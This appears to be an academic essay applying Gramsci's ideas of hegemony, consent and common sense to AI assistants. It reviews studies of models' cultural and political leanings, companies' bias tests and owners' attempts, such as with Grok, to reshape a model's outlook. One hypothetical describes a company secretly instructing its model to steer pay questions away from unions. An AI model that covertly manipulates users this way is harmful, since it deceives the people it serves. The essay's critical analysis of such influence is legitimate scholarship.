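In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner doubted that the ideas of ruling groups had ever reached most people. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, notes that many scholars credit the book with destroying the usual theory of ideology. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner agreed that ruling groups have ideologies but argued that these mostly hold the ruling group itself together. In the Middle Ages, for instance, Christian teaching on marriage helped landowning families keep their estates intact, while the church had much less influence on what peasants believed. By the time mass schooling and broadcasting could reach nearly everyone, the dominant outlook had become less coherent. The three sociologists thought workers obeyed mainly because they depended on wages, a pressure Marx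 had called the "dull compulsion" of economic relations.

Gramsci thought popular beliefs were fragmentary and inconsistent, and he did not assume that peasants in southern Italy knew the work of intellectuals such as Croce. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner found something similar. Their finding is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a capitalist society holds together because most people believe in capitalism, but it is less of a problem for Gramsci. Sau cites their book to support the point that Gramsci's concepts do not make ideology the main source of consent. Roberts similarly calls the standard theory of false consciousness "worthless" but wants to keep the tradition that runs through Gramsci, which treats ideology as the institutional norms and everyday practices that shape how people act.

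Under this defence, consent can be fragmentary, passive and confined largely to intermediaries, so almost any quiet society will appear to have it. Gramscians therefore have to say what the absence of consent would look like. One reasonable answer is that consent was absent if people stop complying as soon as they can do so with little risk or effort.

### Economic necessity and habit

The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations obey a single tyrant who has only the power they give him. Roberts recounts his three explanations: people born under a tyrant are used to serving, most are easily distracted by games and spectacles, and the few who see through this can be bought with a share of the plunder. On this account, nearly everyone obeys without having accepted the tyrant's plans for society.

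A recent argument called "post-hegemony" explains social order mainly by habit. According to Sau, its main proponent, Jon Beasley-Murray, starts from the fact that many people no longer trust politicians or take official values seriously, yet go on behaving much as before. He concludes that routines hold society together, at a level below conscious belief. He borrows from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who compared social life to a game that absorbs the players so fully that they stop noticing its rules. Economic necessity also shapes behaviour regardless of belief, since a worker with no land or savings has to take a job whatever she thinks of capitalism. Sau agrees with much of this, and argues that inside a firm, necessity makes people take the job and habit helps them endure it.

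But habit cannot be the whole explanation. Roberts observes that La Boétie's appeal to custom doesn't explain how free people came to serve in the first place. Habits also break. Sau points out that economic crises destroy workers' routines and leave them uncertain and angry, and that politicians then compete to tell them who is to blame. This competition suggests that beliefs still matter.

Gramsci's account of consent allowed for both habit and necessity. In his notes on Henry Ford's car factories, he wrote that American industrialists had reorganised work by combining force (the destruction of trade unions) with persuasion (high wages, social benefits and "extremely subtle" propaganda). He concluded that hegemony in America "is born in the factory" and needs very few professional intellectuals. He also asked how a society turns "necessity and coercion into 'freedom'", so that people willingly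 do what they would have had to do anyway.

The best reply to the argument from necessity is that necessity leaves many choices open. A worker who needs money can work overtime, ask for a raise, change jobs or organise a strike, and her need doesn't determine which of these occurs to her or which seems respectable. Necessity and habit probably explain most everyday obedience. Consent matters most where people have some room to choose, which is a smaller role than many of Gramsci's readers have given it.

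### What the user of an assistant accepts

Suppose the woman from the warehouse tells an assistant that her pay is too low and asks what she should do. It suggests that she look up what similar jobs pay, list her achievements, ask her manager for a meeting, practise what she will say, and consider applying elsewhere if he refuses to raise her pay. This advice is decent, but it doesn't mention that she could compare wages with her colleagues, approach the manager together with them or join a union, although most private-sector employees in the United States have a legal right to do all three.

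She might accept up to four things: using the assistant at all, its settings, this particular answer, and the framing behind the answer, in which pay is a price that each worker agrees privately with her employer. Accepting one does not commit her to the others. She may use the assistant every day because it writes good emails, but think little of its advice on anything else. She has probably never opened the settings, where she could have asked it to mention unions, and leaving them unchanged shows about as much consent as not returning the form about night shifts.

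Users can also accept an answer's framing but not its advice, or the reverse. If she knows that her manager never gives raises, she may ignore the advice about a meeting and start looking for another job, rejecting most of the answer but still treating pay as an individual matter. A union organiser might use the tips for a meeting next week while still regarding pay as a matter for the whole warehouse.

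Gramsci's kind of consent concerns how an assistant frames its answers, because only the framing involves a direction for social life. A company's user numbers show that people accept its product, and a thumbs-up shows that somebody liked an answer, but neither reveals much about whether people accept the outlook behind it. The framing is also harder to refuse than the product or the answer, because a user would have to notice that an option was missing. Only experiments can establish how often users do.

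She may have held this view of pay before she opened the app. She already says pay is between each worker and the boss, so the answer agrees with the outlook she states. It leaves out the outlook she acts on when she slows down with the others. In Lukes's terms, this omission keeps an issue off the agenda, which is the second dimension of power. It would become the third dimension only if, after many such answers, she no longer saw low pay as a grievance she shared with anyone.

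### The same advice in four situations

Suppose first that the assistant argues openly. It tells her she could organise with her colleagues but recommends against it, because a union drive might take a year and most of the staff leave within six months. It also gives the best argument for organising. If she agrees and books the meeting, the assistant has persuaded her, and she consents to its answer. It has not coerced her, although the manager she will meet can still dismiss her. But she has made only one decision about one warehouse. To consent actively in Gramsci's sense, she would have to come to believe that pay in general ought to be settled one person at a time.

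In another version, the company behind the assistant caused the omission deliberately. It sells software to large employers and has secretly instructed the model to steer questions about pay away from unions. "Without coercion" is still accurate, because nobody has threatened her. Whether "consent" is accurate depends on the kind of consent. Patients' consent to surgery is valid only if the doctor has told them the relevant facts, and by that standard she hasn't consented to the answer. Gramsci's term describes an attitude and doesn't require her to be well informed, so she could be consenting passively to the framing. But the most important fact about the case is that she was manipulated, which "consented without coercion" leaves out. Her acceptance may well disappear if she reads about the instructions in a newspaper.

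The omission could also be unintended. Perhaps the training text contained thousands of columns about asking for a raise and far fewer about organising a workplace, and raters liked answers that she could act on by herself. In that case nobody has manipulated her, since nobody was trying to influence her view of unions. The effect resembles a nudge that nobody designed. "Without coercion" is accurate here, and passive consent is a fair description if she goes along with the framing and would still do so after somebody pointed out the alternative. If she would immediately say that she had never thought of it, she had not known about an option. Gramsci would not have needed a plot, but he would have asked whose direction she was accepting, and an accident in the training text does not by itself involve a leading group.

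In the last version, which differs most from the others, her employer requires staff to put all questions about pay to its own assistant, and managers can read the conversations. She uses it because she could lose her job if she refused, so she doesn't consent in any useful sense. Economic pressure may not be force in the strict sense, but "without coercion" is still misleading here, even if the assistant's answer is word for word the same as before.

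She still has her own views about the answer and the framing, and may despise both, but the conversations will not show it. If she knows her manager may be reading, she has good reason to thank the assistant politely and say nothing about her colleagues, so the record becomes a public transcript in Scott's sense. An employer who took it as evidence of consent would make the mistake Scott attributed to scholars of the peasantry. She is more likely to give her real opinion in the car park, as long as she and her colleagues still talk there. If they take their complaints to the assistant instead of to each other, they will be isolated and closely watched. Scott thought this was one of two situations in which people might really come to believe what their superiors wanted.

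## Common sense, and whose outlook assistants give by default

The woman in the warehouse says that pay is between each worker and the boss. She probably can't remember where she picked this up, and nobody has asked her to defend it. Gramsci called such beliefs common sense, or *senso comune*, his term for the whole stock of largely unexamined beliefs that people live by. Unlike the English phrase, it doesn't imply good judgment. A leading group's outlook meets the second condition for hegemony once it enters this stock, because people far outside the group then take it for granted. Whether assistants' defaults could work this way depends on what outlook they contain, and on whether the answers present it as one view among several or as what anybody would think.

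### The folklore of philosophy

Gramsci thought that everyone is a philosopher, though mostly without knowing it. People can't speak without using concepts, and he believed that every language contains elements of a conception of the world. Popular religion and folklore add other elements. Most people adopt this conception from the place where they grow up. Gramsci's examples of its typical teachers include the local priest, the ageing patriarch "whose wisdom is law" and the old woman who has inherited the lore of the witches.

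Gramsci wrote that one person's outlook can contain Stone Age elements, principles of advanced science and prejudices from every past phase of local history. He thought history had deposited in each of us "an infinity of traces, without leaving an inventory", and that anyone who wants to think critically should begin by making that inventory. The parts of an outlook can contradict each other. A man may believe both that hard work always pays off and that people only get ahead through connections, and say whichever suits the occasion.

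Common sense, which Gramsci called "the folklore of philosophy", also varies between groups and changes over time. He thought that religion supplied its main elements, but that Catholicism, though unified on the surface, was really several religions, with different versions for peasants, town workers, women and intellectuals. Older cults and popular heresies had also influenced common sense. Every school of philosophy influences it too, so an argument once known only to a few scholars can become a proverb generations later.

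Gramsci thought common sense had a sound, practical core, which he called good sense. His example is the popular expression "being philosophical about it". He admitted that people use it partly to counsel resignation, but they also use it to advise others to think about what has happened and not let violent impulses carry them away. He wanted political education to start from this core and make it more coherent, instead of introducing a new way of thinking from scratch.

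Unlike common sense, a philosophy or a worked-out ideology has parts that somebody has tried to fit together. A theologian who finds two of his doctrines in conflict has to give one up or explain the conflict away, while a father can hold conflicting opinions about hard work without reconciling them. Gramsci thought most people had never heard of the great philosophical systems, which affected them only from outside, as part of the ruling classes' power. Similarly, hardly any users read the documents in which companies set out their assistants' values, but they encounter the results in advice about a job offer or a raise.

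Gramsci distrusted anyone who cited common sense as proof. Giovanni Gentile, a philosopher who supported Mussolini, had written that "the healthy man believes in God and in the freedom of his spirit". Gramsci asked whether "healthy" meant physically healthy, sane, or just right-thinking. Gentile had taken a belief that some Italians held and attributed it to every normal person. Gramsci wrote that common sense is chaotic enough for people to find anything they like in it. One can properly say only that a certain truth has become part of common sense, which is a historical observation about how far that truth has spread.

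Computer scientists use the phrase "common sense" differently. *Senso comune artificiale* (Murru and Selva, 2025) quotes a definition of "commonsense" as a broad, foundational understanding of the world that most people share, and observes that engineers have made it a measure of performance. A model that expects to see cars, not sofas, driving down a road has some of this understanding. Tests of this ability have an answer key, which is reasonable for questions about roads. But customs about who should pay for a wedding vary, so a key based on answers accepted in Ohio will mark the answers of many families in Punjab wrong.

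An assistant's default answer to a factual question, such as whether a vaccine causes a disease, can simply be correct. Whether divorce is ever justifiable is a contested question of value, so any default answer to it reflects somebody's outlook. Many political questions mix fact and value. For example, whether people who become very rich usually deserve it depends partly on how many inherited their money and partly on what counts as deserving.

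### Models that answer questionnaires for people

In most research on assistants' outlooks, a model answers a questionnaire that people have already answered, and researchers look for the people whose answers are closest to the model's. OpinionQA, an early tool for this, compared models' answers with public opinion polls. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports that, in this comparison, some models often expressed the dominant view of certain groups and underrepresented others.

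Many later studies use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs, and mostly about their values, since 1981. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations with those of OpenAI's GPT, which they asked each question 1,000 times. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its average person. The correlation was −0.70 across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance, so cultural distance statistically accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance. *Which Humans?* describes GPT's outlook as "WEIRD", an acronym psychologists use for Western, educated,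 industrialised, rich and democratic populations.

A smaller test in the same paper bears more directly on the second condition than a survey answer about divorce does, because it shows what a model treats as normal. Psychologists often ask people to complete the sentence "I am..." ten or twenty times. People in WEIRD populations tend to list personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. Atari and colleagues asked GPT 1,100 times to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence, and it mostly gave personal traits. Most people do not live in WEIRD societies, so GPT repeated Gentile's mistake of attributing a local habit to the average person.

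These results are now dated, as is the evaluation of five GPT models that, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), placed them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Models in 2026 still lean the same way, but many lean further than the countries they used to resemble. *The Economist* put World Values Survey questions to 25 frontier models and placed them on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic security to self-expression. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) reproduces long extracts from the article. Most models fell in the same quarter of the map as the Western democracies but were generally more secular than those countries and put more weight on personal freedom. Grok was an exception, with much less secular answers. The models also differed from each other.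 The investor Tunguz (2026) noted that two versions of DeepSeek were "strangers" on the map, so even knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to its outlook.

The largest comparison points the same way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into scores on ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. They did the same for about 95,000 survey respondents. To compare a model with a country, they used a distance that counts both the gap between the two averages and the difference in how widely the answers spread:

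distance² = (gap between averages)² + a term for the difference in spread

Most models were farther from their nearest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484). The gap between averages made up about 92% of the squared distance. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as clustering at or beyond the edge of human values, closest to a type of person who values novelty, power and independence and makes up about a tenth of the survey's respondents.

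It is easy to read too much into "beyond", because a model is a single respondent and a country's average combines millions of people who disagree. A secular student in Stockholm would probably also be some way from the Swedish average, and the student's answers would certainly vary less than Sweden's. Training that favours the majority of raters can narrow a model's answers further. Still, the results rule out the simplest account, that this is the average American's outlook, because most of these models' answers are less religious than the average American's.

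### The same question in another language

If language carries a conception of the world, as Gramsci thought, a model questioned in Chinese might answer as Chinese people would. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested this with ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. They used a 36-item questionnaire about moral priorities and 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. They standardised the ratings to compare which items each respondent rated above others, regardless of how high the ratings were overall.

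Every model that Haslett and colleagues could score was closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones, wherever its developer was based. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly. National averages are a crude standard. On the moral questionnaire, even the Chinese respondents were on average slightly closer to the Americans than to each other. The researchers checked for this and found that each model's lean towards Americans was substantially larger.

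Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey items in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and found that the answers clustered more by language than by model. Both findings can be true, because changing the language can change a model's answers a lot without bringing them closer to the views of the people who speak it. Haslett and colleagues review earlier work that found much the same, with models' moral ratings changing between Western and Eastern languages in ways that didn't match the speakers' views.

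On openly political questions, the effect of language can be more predictable. Hannah Waight and colleagues, whose study *The Economist* described, asked GPT-3.5 and other models such questions in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more answers in its language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. According to Why Evolution Is True, the researchers attributed this to state-controlled media in the training text. A user in such a country may therefore get her government's line on a political dispute and a Californian's view of divorce from the same assistant, a mix about as inconsistent as the common sense Gramsci described.

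### Political slant, and the companies' own tests

*The Economist* gave AI models questions from a regular poll of American voters and used the answers to place the models on economic and social scales. According to extracts in Why Evolution Is True, the models' answers resembled those of Democrats. All except DeepSeek V3.2 gave answers favouring affirmative action for women and minorities. Grok was nearer the centre on economics but just as liberal as the rest on social issues. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning. They also found that a small change to the prompt makes many models' answers more neutral and more trusted.

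The companies' own tests give a very different impression. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes writing about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that run from an angry liberal phrasing to an angry conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
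- expressing political opinions as its own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias), the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Answers to neutral questions showed little or no bias. Angry questions produced more, and angry liberal questions produced the most. OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. At the July 2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, that could be up to 250,000 answers daily. The percentage is a poor guide to bias in answers to political questions, because it covers all answers, including recipes and spreadsheet formulas.

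A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison was not entirely fair to GPT-5, which had no system prompt, while Claude had one that told it to be even-handed. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference, though Gemini came first without one.

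Anthropic used its own model as the grader, which could have favoured the company. When it repeated part of the exercise with GPT-5 as the grader, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that in some of the remaining disagreements, GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. A grader may therefore miss unequal treatment when the assistant's answer is polite.

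*The Economist* asked models which policies they favour, while the companies tested whether models serve both sides equally well. A model can lean left and still score 95% on the companies' measure, just as a lawyer with strong opinions can write good briefs for either party. That measure is probably more relevant to users who ask political questions, but it can miss common sense, because both tests depend on disputes that Americans already recognise, and common sense consists largely of what people don't dispute. The advice to the woman in the warehouse would probably score very well, since it contains no political opinion, refusal or charged language. OpenAI's check for one-sided coverage could in principle catch the missing union, but only if the grader treated a question about a raise as having more than one side.

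### Questionnaires and conversations

OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover a narrow slice of everyday use and miss how bias appears in open-ended answers. Users seldom ask an assistant to rate divorce from 1 to 10, for example. There is good evidence for this objection. Haslett and colleagues instructed twenty models to reply only with a number, but five still refused some items every time, including whether abortion is justifiable. When *The Economist* asked Claude whether children should learn at school that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Claude set out both sides and declined to choose, so a forced score on that question would describe an answer that users never see.

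Some newer tests are even stricter about making models choose. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* requires models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 to choose between two people, two companies or two countries thousands of times, then ranks the options from the results. This may reveal preferences that a model has been trained not to volunteer. But few users will ever ask an assistant to make choices like these, such as between Norway and Japan.

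Researchers can also study what assistants tell people in real conversations. *Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, examined hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5. It found 3,307 distinct values that the models stated or showed in their answers, and studied how these varied with context. That variety alone makes a position on two axes, or even ten, unlikely to predict what a particular user reads.

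Murru and Selva took an intermediate approach, asking open-ended questions as invented users. In November 2024, just after Italy had made it a crime for Italians even to arrange surrogate motherhood abroad, they asked ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the practice. They posed as Italian men and women who said they were right-wing, said they were left-wing or gave no political position. They asked why Italy bans surrogacy when other countries allow it, what positions Italians take, what the assistant itself thought and what the user could do.

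Both assistants began with the law, then covered ethics and religion, the exploitation of poor women, and medical and psychological risks, in much the same way for everyone. Murru and Selva call this shared repertoire "artificial common sense". The assistants still adjusted the details to the user. For example, they gave only left-wing women the feminist argument that women should be free to decide for themselves.

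In the most revealing answer, ChatGPT told a woman that in places with less Catholic influence, such as the United States and Canada, questions about assisted reproduction depend less on absolute moral principles, which makes it easier to regulate surrogacy as a medical and social service. Murru and Selva point out that this answer assumes secularism and regulation are good. One could also read it as simply describing why laws differ. But a Catholic who thinks the dignity of mothers is an absolute principle might notice that the answer describes her view as an influence on the law and the alternative as a medical and social service.

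The researchers ran each prompt only once. They argue that any answer an assistant gives is one that a real user could have received, which is a good defence of the claim that such answers occur, but the differences they report between men and women could still be chance. The prompts were also worded differently. The women's prompts included "What would you advise me?", while the men's asked how an Italian man can go about surrogacy, so unsurprisingly ChatGPT gave a woman more personal advice, including a sort of examination of conscience. The shared repertoire is much better supported, because it recurred across two assistants and six kinds of user. Both models are now several generations old, but the method would be easy to repeat.

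Murru and Selva conclude that the main danger is less disinformation than standard repertoires that gradually become fixed and that look pluralistic but leave out positions outside the mainstream. Their study and the "average person" test are the best support for the second condition. Both concern what an answer takes for granted, and in both a particular view of the self or of religion passed as the normal one. The condition has less support on openly partisan questions, where assistants often present more than one side.

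### Could the models simply be right?

Models can agree for reasons other than ideology. If 25 models all answer that vaccines don't cause autism, they agree because the evidence is strong, and an assistant that gave the other side equal time would be worse. Tests of political slant can score accurate answers as biased if one party's voters are more often wrong about some fact.

The objection is stronger for factual questions than for those that mix fact and value. *The Economist* asked four assistants whether people who become very rich usually deserve their success. Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partially disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed, on the ground that many of the ultra-wealthy inherited their fortunes. The share who inherited is a matter of record, and all four could accept the same figure, but they would still differ over whether a founder who was both talented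 and lucky deserves a billion dollars.

Asking a model the same question in different languages partly tests whether its answer follows the evidence. The evidence on whether a government's policy worked is the same in every language, so if a model's verdict changes with the language of the question, something other than the evidence is responsible. The study by Waight and colleagues found models whose verdicts changed in this way. A consistent verdict may still be slanted, though, since the models that Haslett and colleagues tested kept their lean in Chinese.

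A defender of the models could say that they agree on contested values because one side has the better reasons. *The Economist*'s models all took the same position on same-sex marriage, and perhaps anyone who thought hard enough about it would too. Gramsci would not have dismissed this argument, since he wrote that common sense is so hostile to anything new that a new truth must have exceptional evidence behind it to become part of it.

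But agreement is evidence of good reasoning only if the parties reached it independently, and these models were trained on much the same text. Agreement among 25 of them on contested values is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 25. *The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text written before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important, gave law and order more weight than any frontier model's did, and described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". The age of its training text explains these answers better than more careful reasoning does.

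## Who leads: the companies, states and writers behind an assistant

The pride Talkie expresses in being a citizen of Great Britain came from writers who are nearly all dead. Nobody is using the model to lead people back to the British Empire, so its outlook has no leadership behind it. The same might be true of the secular, individualist answers of today's assistants, which may just reflect what certain people happened to write. Besides an outlook, hegemony requires a leading group, organisers, concessions and force in reserve. The possible leaders are the owners of the AI companies, the governments that regulate those companies and, less obviously, the people who wrote the training text.

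### Organic and traditional intellectuals

A class that wants to lead a society needs people to develop and spread its outlook. In *The Intellectuals*, published after his death, Gramsci (1949) divided these people into two kinds. One kind, organic intellectuals, arises together with a class and makes it aware of its role in politics as well as in the economy. Industrial capitalists, for example, brought with them engineers, economists, and the organisers of a new culture and a new legal system. A few employers do this work themselves, since they already have to win the confidence of investors and customers. The rest choose deputies, whom Gramsci calls "specialised employees".

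In Gramsci's account, capitalists had organic intellectuals before workers did. Gramsci wanted workers to have their own, and he tried to develop them through his review in Turin. Zuckerman describes organic intellectuals as thinkers who emerge from the working classes, which leaves out those of the capitalists.

Traditional intellectuals are the ones a rising class finds already in place. Gramsci's main example is the clergy, who had controlled schooling, morality and charity for centuries. Because their profession had outlasted many governments, they considered themselves independent of whoever ruled. Gramsci thought this independence was largely an illusion. The clergy had been bound to the landed aristocracy, and the philosopher Croce, who felt close to Plato and Aristotle, did not hide his links with the heads of FIAT and the chemical firm Montecatini. A rising class tries to win these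 intellectuals over, and Gramsci thought it succeeds faster when it already has many organic intellectuals of its own.

Gramsci defined intellectuals by their function in society rather than by how they think. He remarked that everyone fries a couple of eggs at some time, but that doesn't make everyone a cook. His definition therefore covers a long hierarchy, from the creators of sciences and philosophies down to the humblest popularisers of existing knowledge.

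An assistant is better regarded as something the intellectuals in this hierarchy use, like a catechism, than as one of them, though it surprises its makers more often than a catechism does. It resembles the intellectuals near the bottom because it passes on what others have written, and people consult it about contracts and permits much as southern peasants consulted the village notary. But the notary had interests of his own. He could side with the peasants, or the landowners could win him over. An assistant comes from no class and has no loyalty to one, and a company can retrain it without having to win it over.

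The staff who write an assistant's rules fit the concept much better. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that they have to decide which questions have a right answer, whose views deserve a hearing, and how to treat a user who disagrees. These staff are specialised employees who organise a company's relations with the public, which is close to Gramsci's description of deputies. Many may well think of themselves as independent, as Croce did.

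The journalists, academics and Wikipedia editors whose writing is in the training text are more like traditional intellectuals. In Gramsci's account, a rising class has to win such people over, but AI companies copied their writing without persuading them of anything. The writers' values came with the text, which could explain why one billionaire's own assistant disagreed with him.

### Four answers to the question of who leads

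*Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024) argues that assistants' defaults express the class interest of their owners. It starts from Marx's claim that the ideas a society regards as objective and neutral are those that suit its ruling class. For-profit corporations make nearly all the major models and control the later stages of training, and they have an incentive to protect their class interests. Kronlund-Drouault concludes that they steer models towards capitalism and liberalism, and that an assistant's apparent neutrality is therefore itself an expression of hegemony.

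Kronlund-Drouault's experiment supports only the premise about control. After training GPT-2, a small early model, on Trotskyist texts, Kronlund-Drouault measured the distances between words in the model's internal representation of their meanings. "Fascism" and "capitalism" moved much closer together, from 2,199 to 385, while "communism" and "authoritarianism" moved apart, from 1,523 to 5,345. The pairs were hand-picked, but the results suggest that a trainer can change a model's political associations. They don't show that any company has done so in the interest of its class. Kronlund-Drouault admits that the theory cannot explain conflicts over gender. The theory is also hard to refute, because Kronlund-Drouault places the French company Mistral's models slightly to the left of GPT and Claude but still counts them as within the dominant ideology.

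Zuckerman argues that models absorb values as well as facts from their training text, that this text is written disproportionately by Western, educated people, and that all the major developers draw on much the same pool of it. He also argues that owners struggle to remove what their models have absorbed, and cites Elon Musk's assistant Grok as evidence. When users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, the answer was often Musk. When asked about the most pressing problem facing humanity, its answer was misinformation, until Musk objected and the answer changed to low fertility rates. Zuckerman infers that xAI, the company behind Grok, had tried deeper methods of changing the model, failed, and resorted to rewriting the system prompt.

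As a prolific blogger, Zuckerman counts himself among the "historic bloc" whose outlook these models preserve. For Gramsci, though, a historical bloc also needs economic arrangements that hold it together, and bloggers gained no power over anyone when a company copied their posts. Zuckerman may be right about where the outlook came from, but he has not identified a leading group.

Bahrami (2025), a design researcher at Lancaster University, proposes the concept of "AIgemony", in which AI facilitates hegemony without causing it, by helping certain people spread "dominant narratives". Bahrami's example is the American Dream, which promises success to anyone who works hard and so makes poverty look like a personal failing. Because algorithms operate with some autonomy and their influence on meaning feeds back on itself, Bahrami considers AIgemony internally unstable and says it does not automatically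 benefit the ruling elite.

Instability is less of a departure from Gramsci than Bahrami suggests, since Gramsci's leading groups also had to keep compromising to keep their position. The claim about the elite is a bigger departure. If AIgemony benefits no group in particular, it is hard to see why it is a form of hegemony, even though an elite can lose control of a tool, as Musk's experience suggests.

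Lyu's *Artificial Intelligence Hegemony* goes further and describes hegemony without a conscious leader. Models reproduce the most common patterns in their data, platforms promote whatever attracts attention, and the result gradually starts to look normal. Lyu's best example is the Chinese word *yǐnsī*, which dictionaries translate as "privacy" but can also suggest shame or improper concealment. A scholar who accepts an AI model's English equivalent may lose that meaning before the research has begun, without anyone having intended it.

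This is a good description of how a default can spread. But Gramsci called unplanned accumulations of this kind "common sense" and used "hegemony" for the work of a group that organises and leads. Some of Lyu's other cases do involve people with obvious aims, such as French far-right campaigners who used AI-generated images to spread anti-immigration narratives in 2024. Those cases fit Bahrami's account better than Lyu's own.

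### Do models reflect their creators?

Many people cite *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) for the view that companies and countries put their own outlook into their models. The researchers tested 19 models on 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. They first asked each model simply to describe a person, such as the whistleblower Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They had also tagged each person with political positions to work out which positions each model tended to favour.

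This method is less artificial than the questionnaires common in this field, because people do ask assistants who somebody is. One weakness is that each model rated its own text, so a model with a strong slant might rate slanted text as neutral.

The models differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the scale. Gemini rated people associated with inclusivity and sustainability more favourably, while Grok gave higher ratings to those associated with national sovereignty.

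The title goes beyond these results, because Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' ideology and say they did not try to identify what caused the differences. A Chinese model may praise Chinese leaders because of its training text, its developer's opinions or the law. The American results also fit poorly with the theory that models reflect their owners' views, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Musk's, while Meta's resembled Google's.

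Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models' moral priorities are closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about Chinese models, because the two studies covered different topics. A government or company can list sensitive politicians and check what a model writes about them. Listing every assumption about family, work and divorce would be much harder, so those assumptions probably still come from the training text. If so, owners and governments have the most control over the topics where users are most likely to suspect it.

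### What happened to Grok

Grok is the best test of whether an owner can change a model's defaults, because Musk has said publicly what he dislikes about them. In July 2025 its system prompt described subjective viewpoints in the media as biased and told the model not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them, according to Fortune (2025). The *New York Times* repeatedly asked Grok questions from an ideology survey as the model was updated. FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July the answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder attributes most of the shifts to simple prompt changes, which are quick and inexpensive to make.

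Other tests from that period suggest that Musk had achieved little. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that in the survey of more than 10,000 Americans by Andrew Hall and his coauthors, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of 30 political questions. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, respondents judged Grok the most left-wing model. Promptfoo, which sells software for evaluating models, placed Grok 4 to the right of most competitors but still left of centre in *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The results could differ partly because people judged the answers in the survey, while Promptfoo used AI models as judges.

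Zuckerman gave his lecture in November 2025, when this evidence supported his argument, but Grok has since changed. In March 2026, Musk and xAI were promoting Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" platform (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). An owner's advertising is weak evidence of a model's political lean, but two independent tests later that year also found that Grok leaned conservative.

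Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with assistants from six developers. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about a topic such as abortion, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. It also gave in to climate sceptics more than any other assistant. Timoneda's data do not show why Grok changed. An audit that simulated only an average user would probably have missed the change.

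In October 2026, a research group called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in each of 479 American elections, three times per election, and told them not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports the full counts. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers (97%) in which it picked a major-party candidate, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). Each model also refused more than 300 times.

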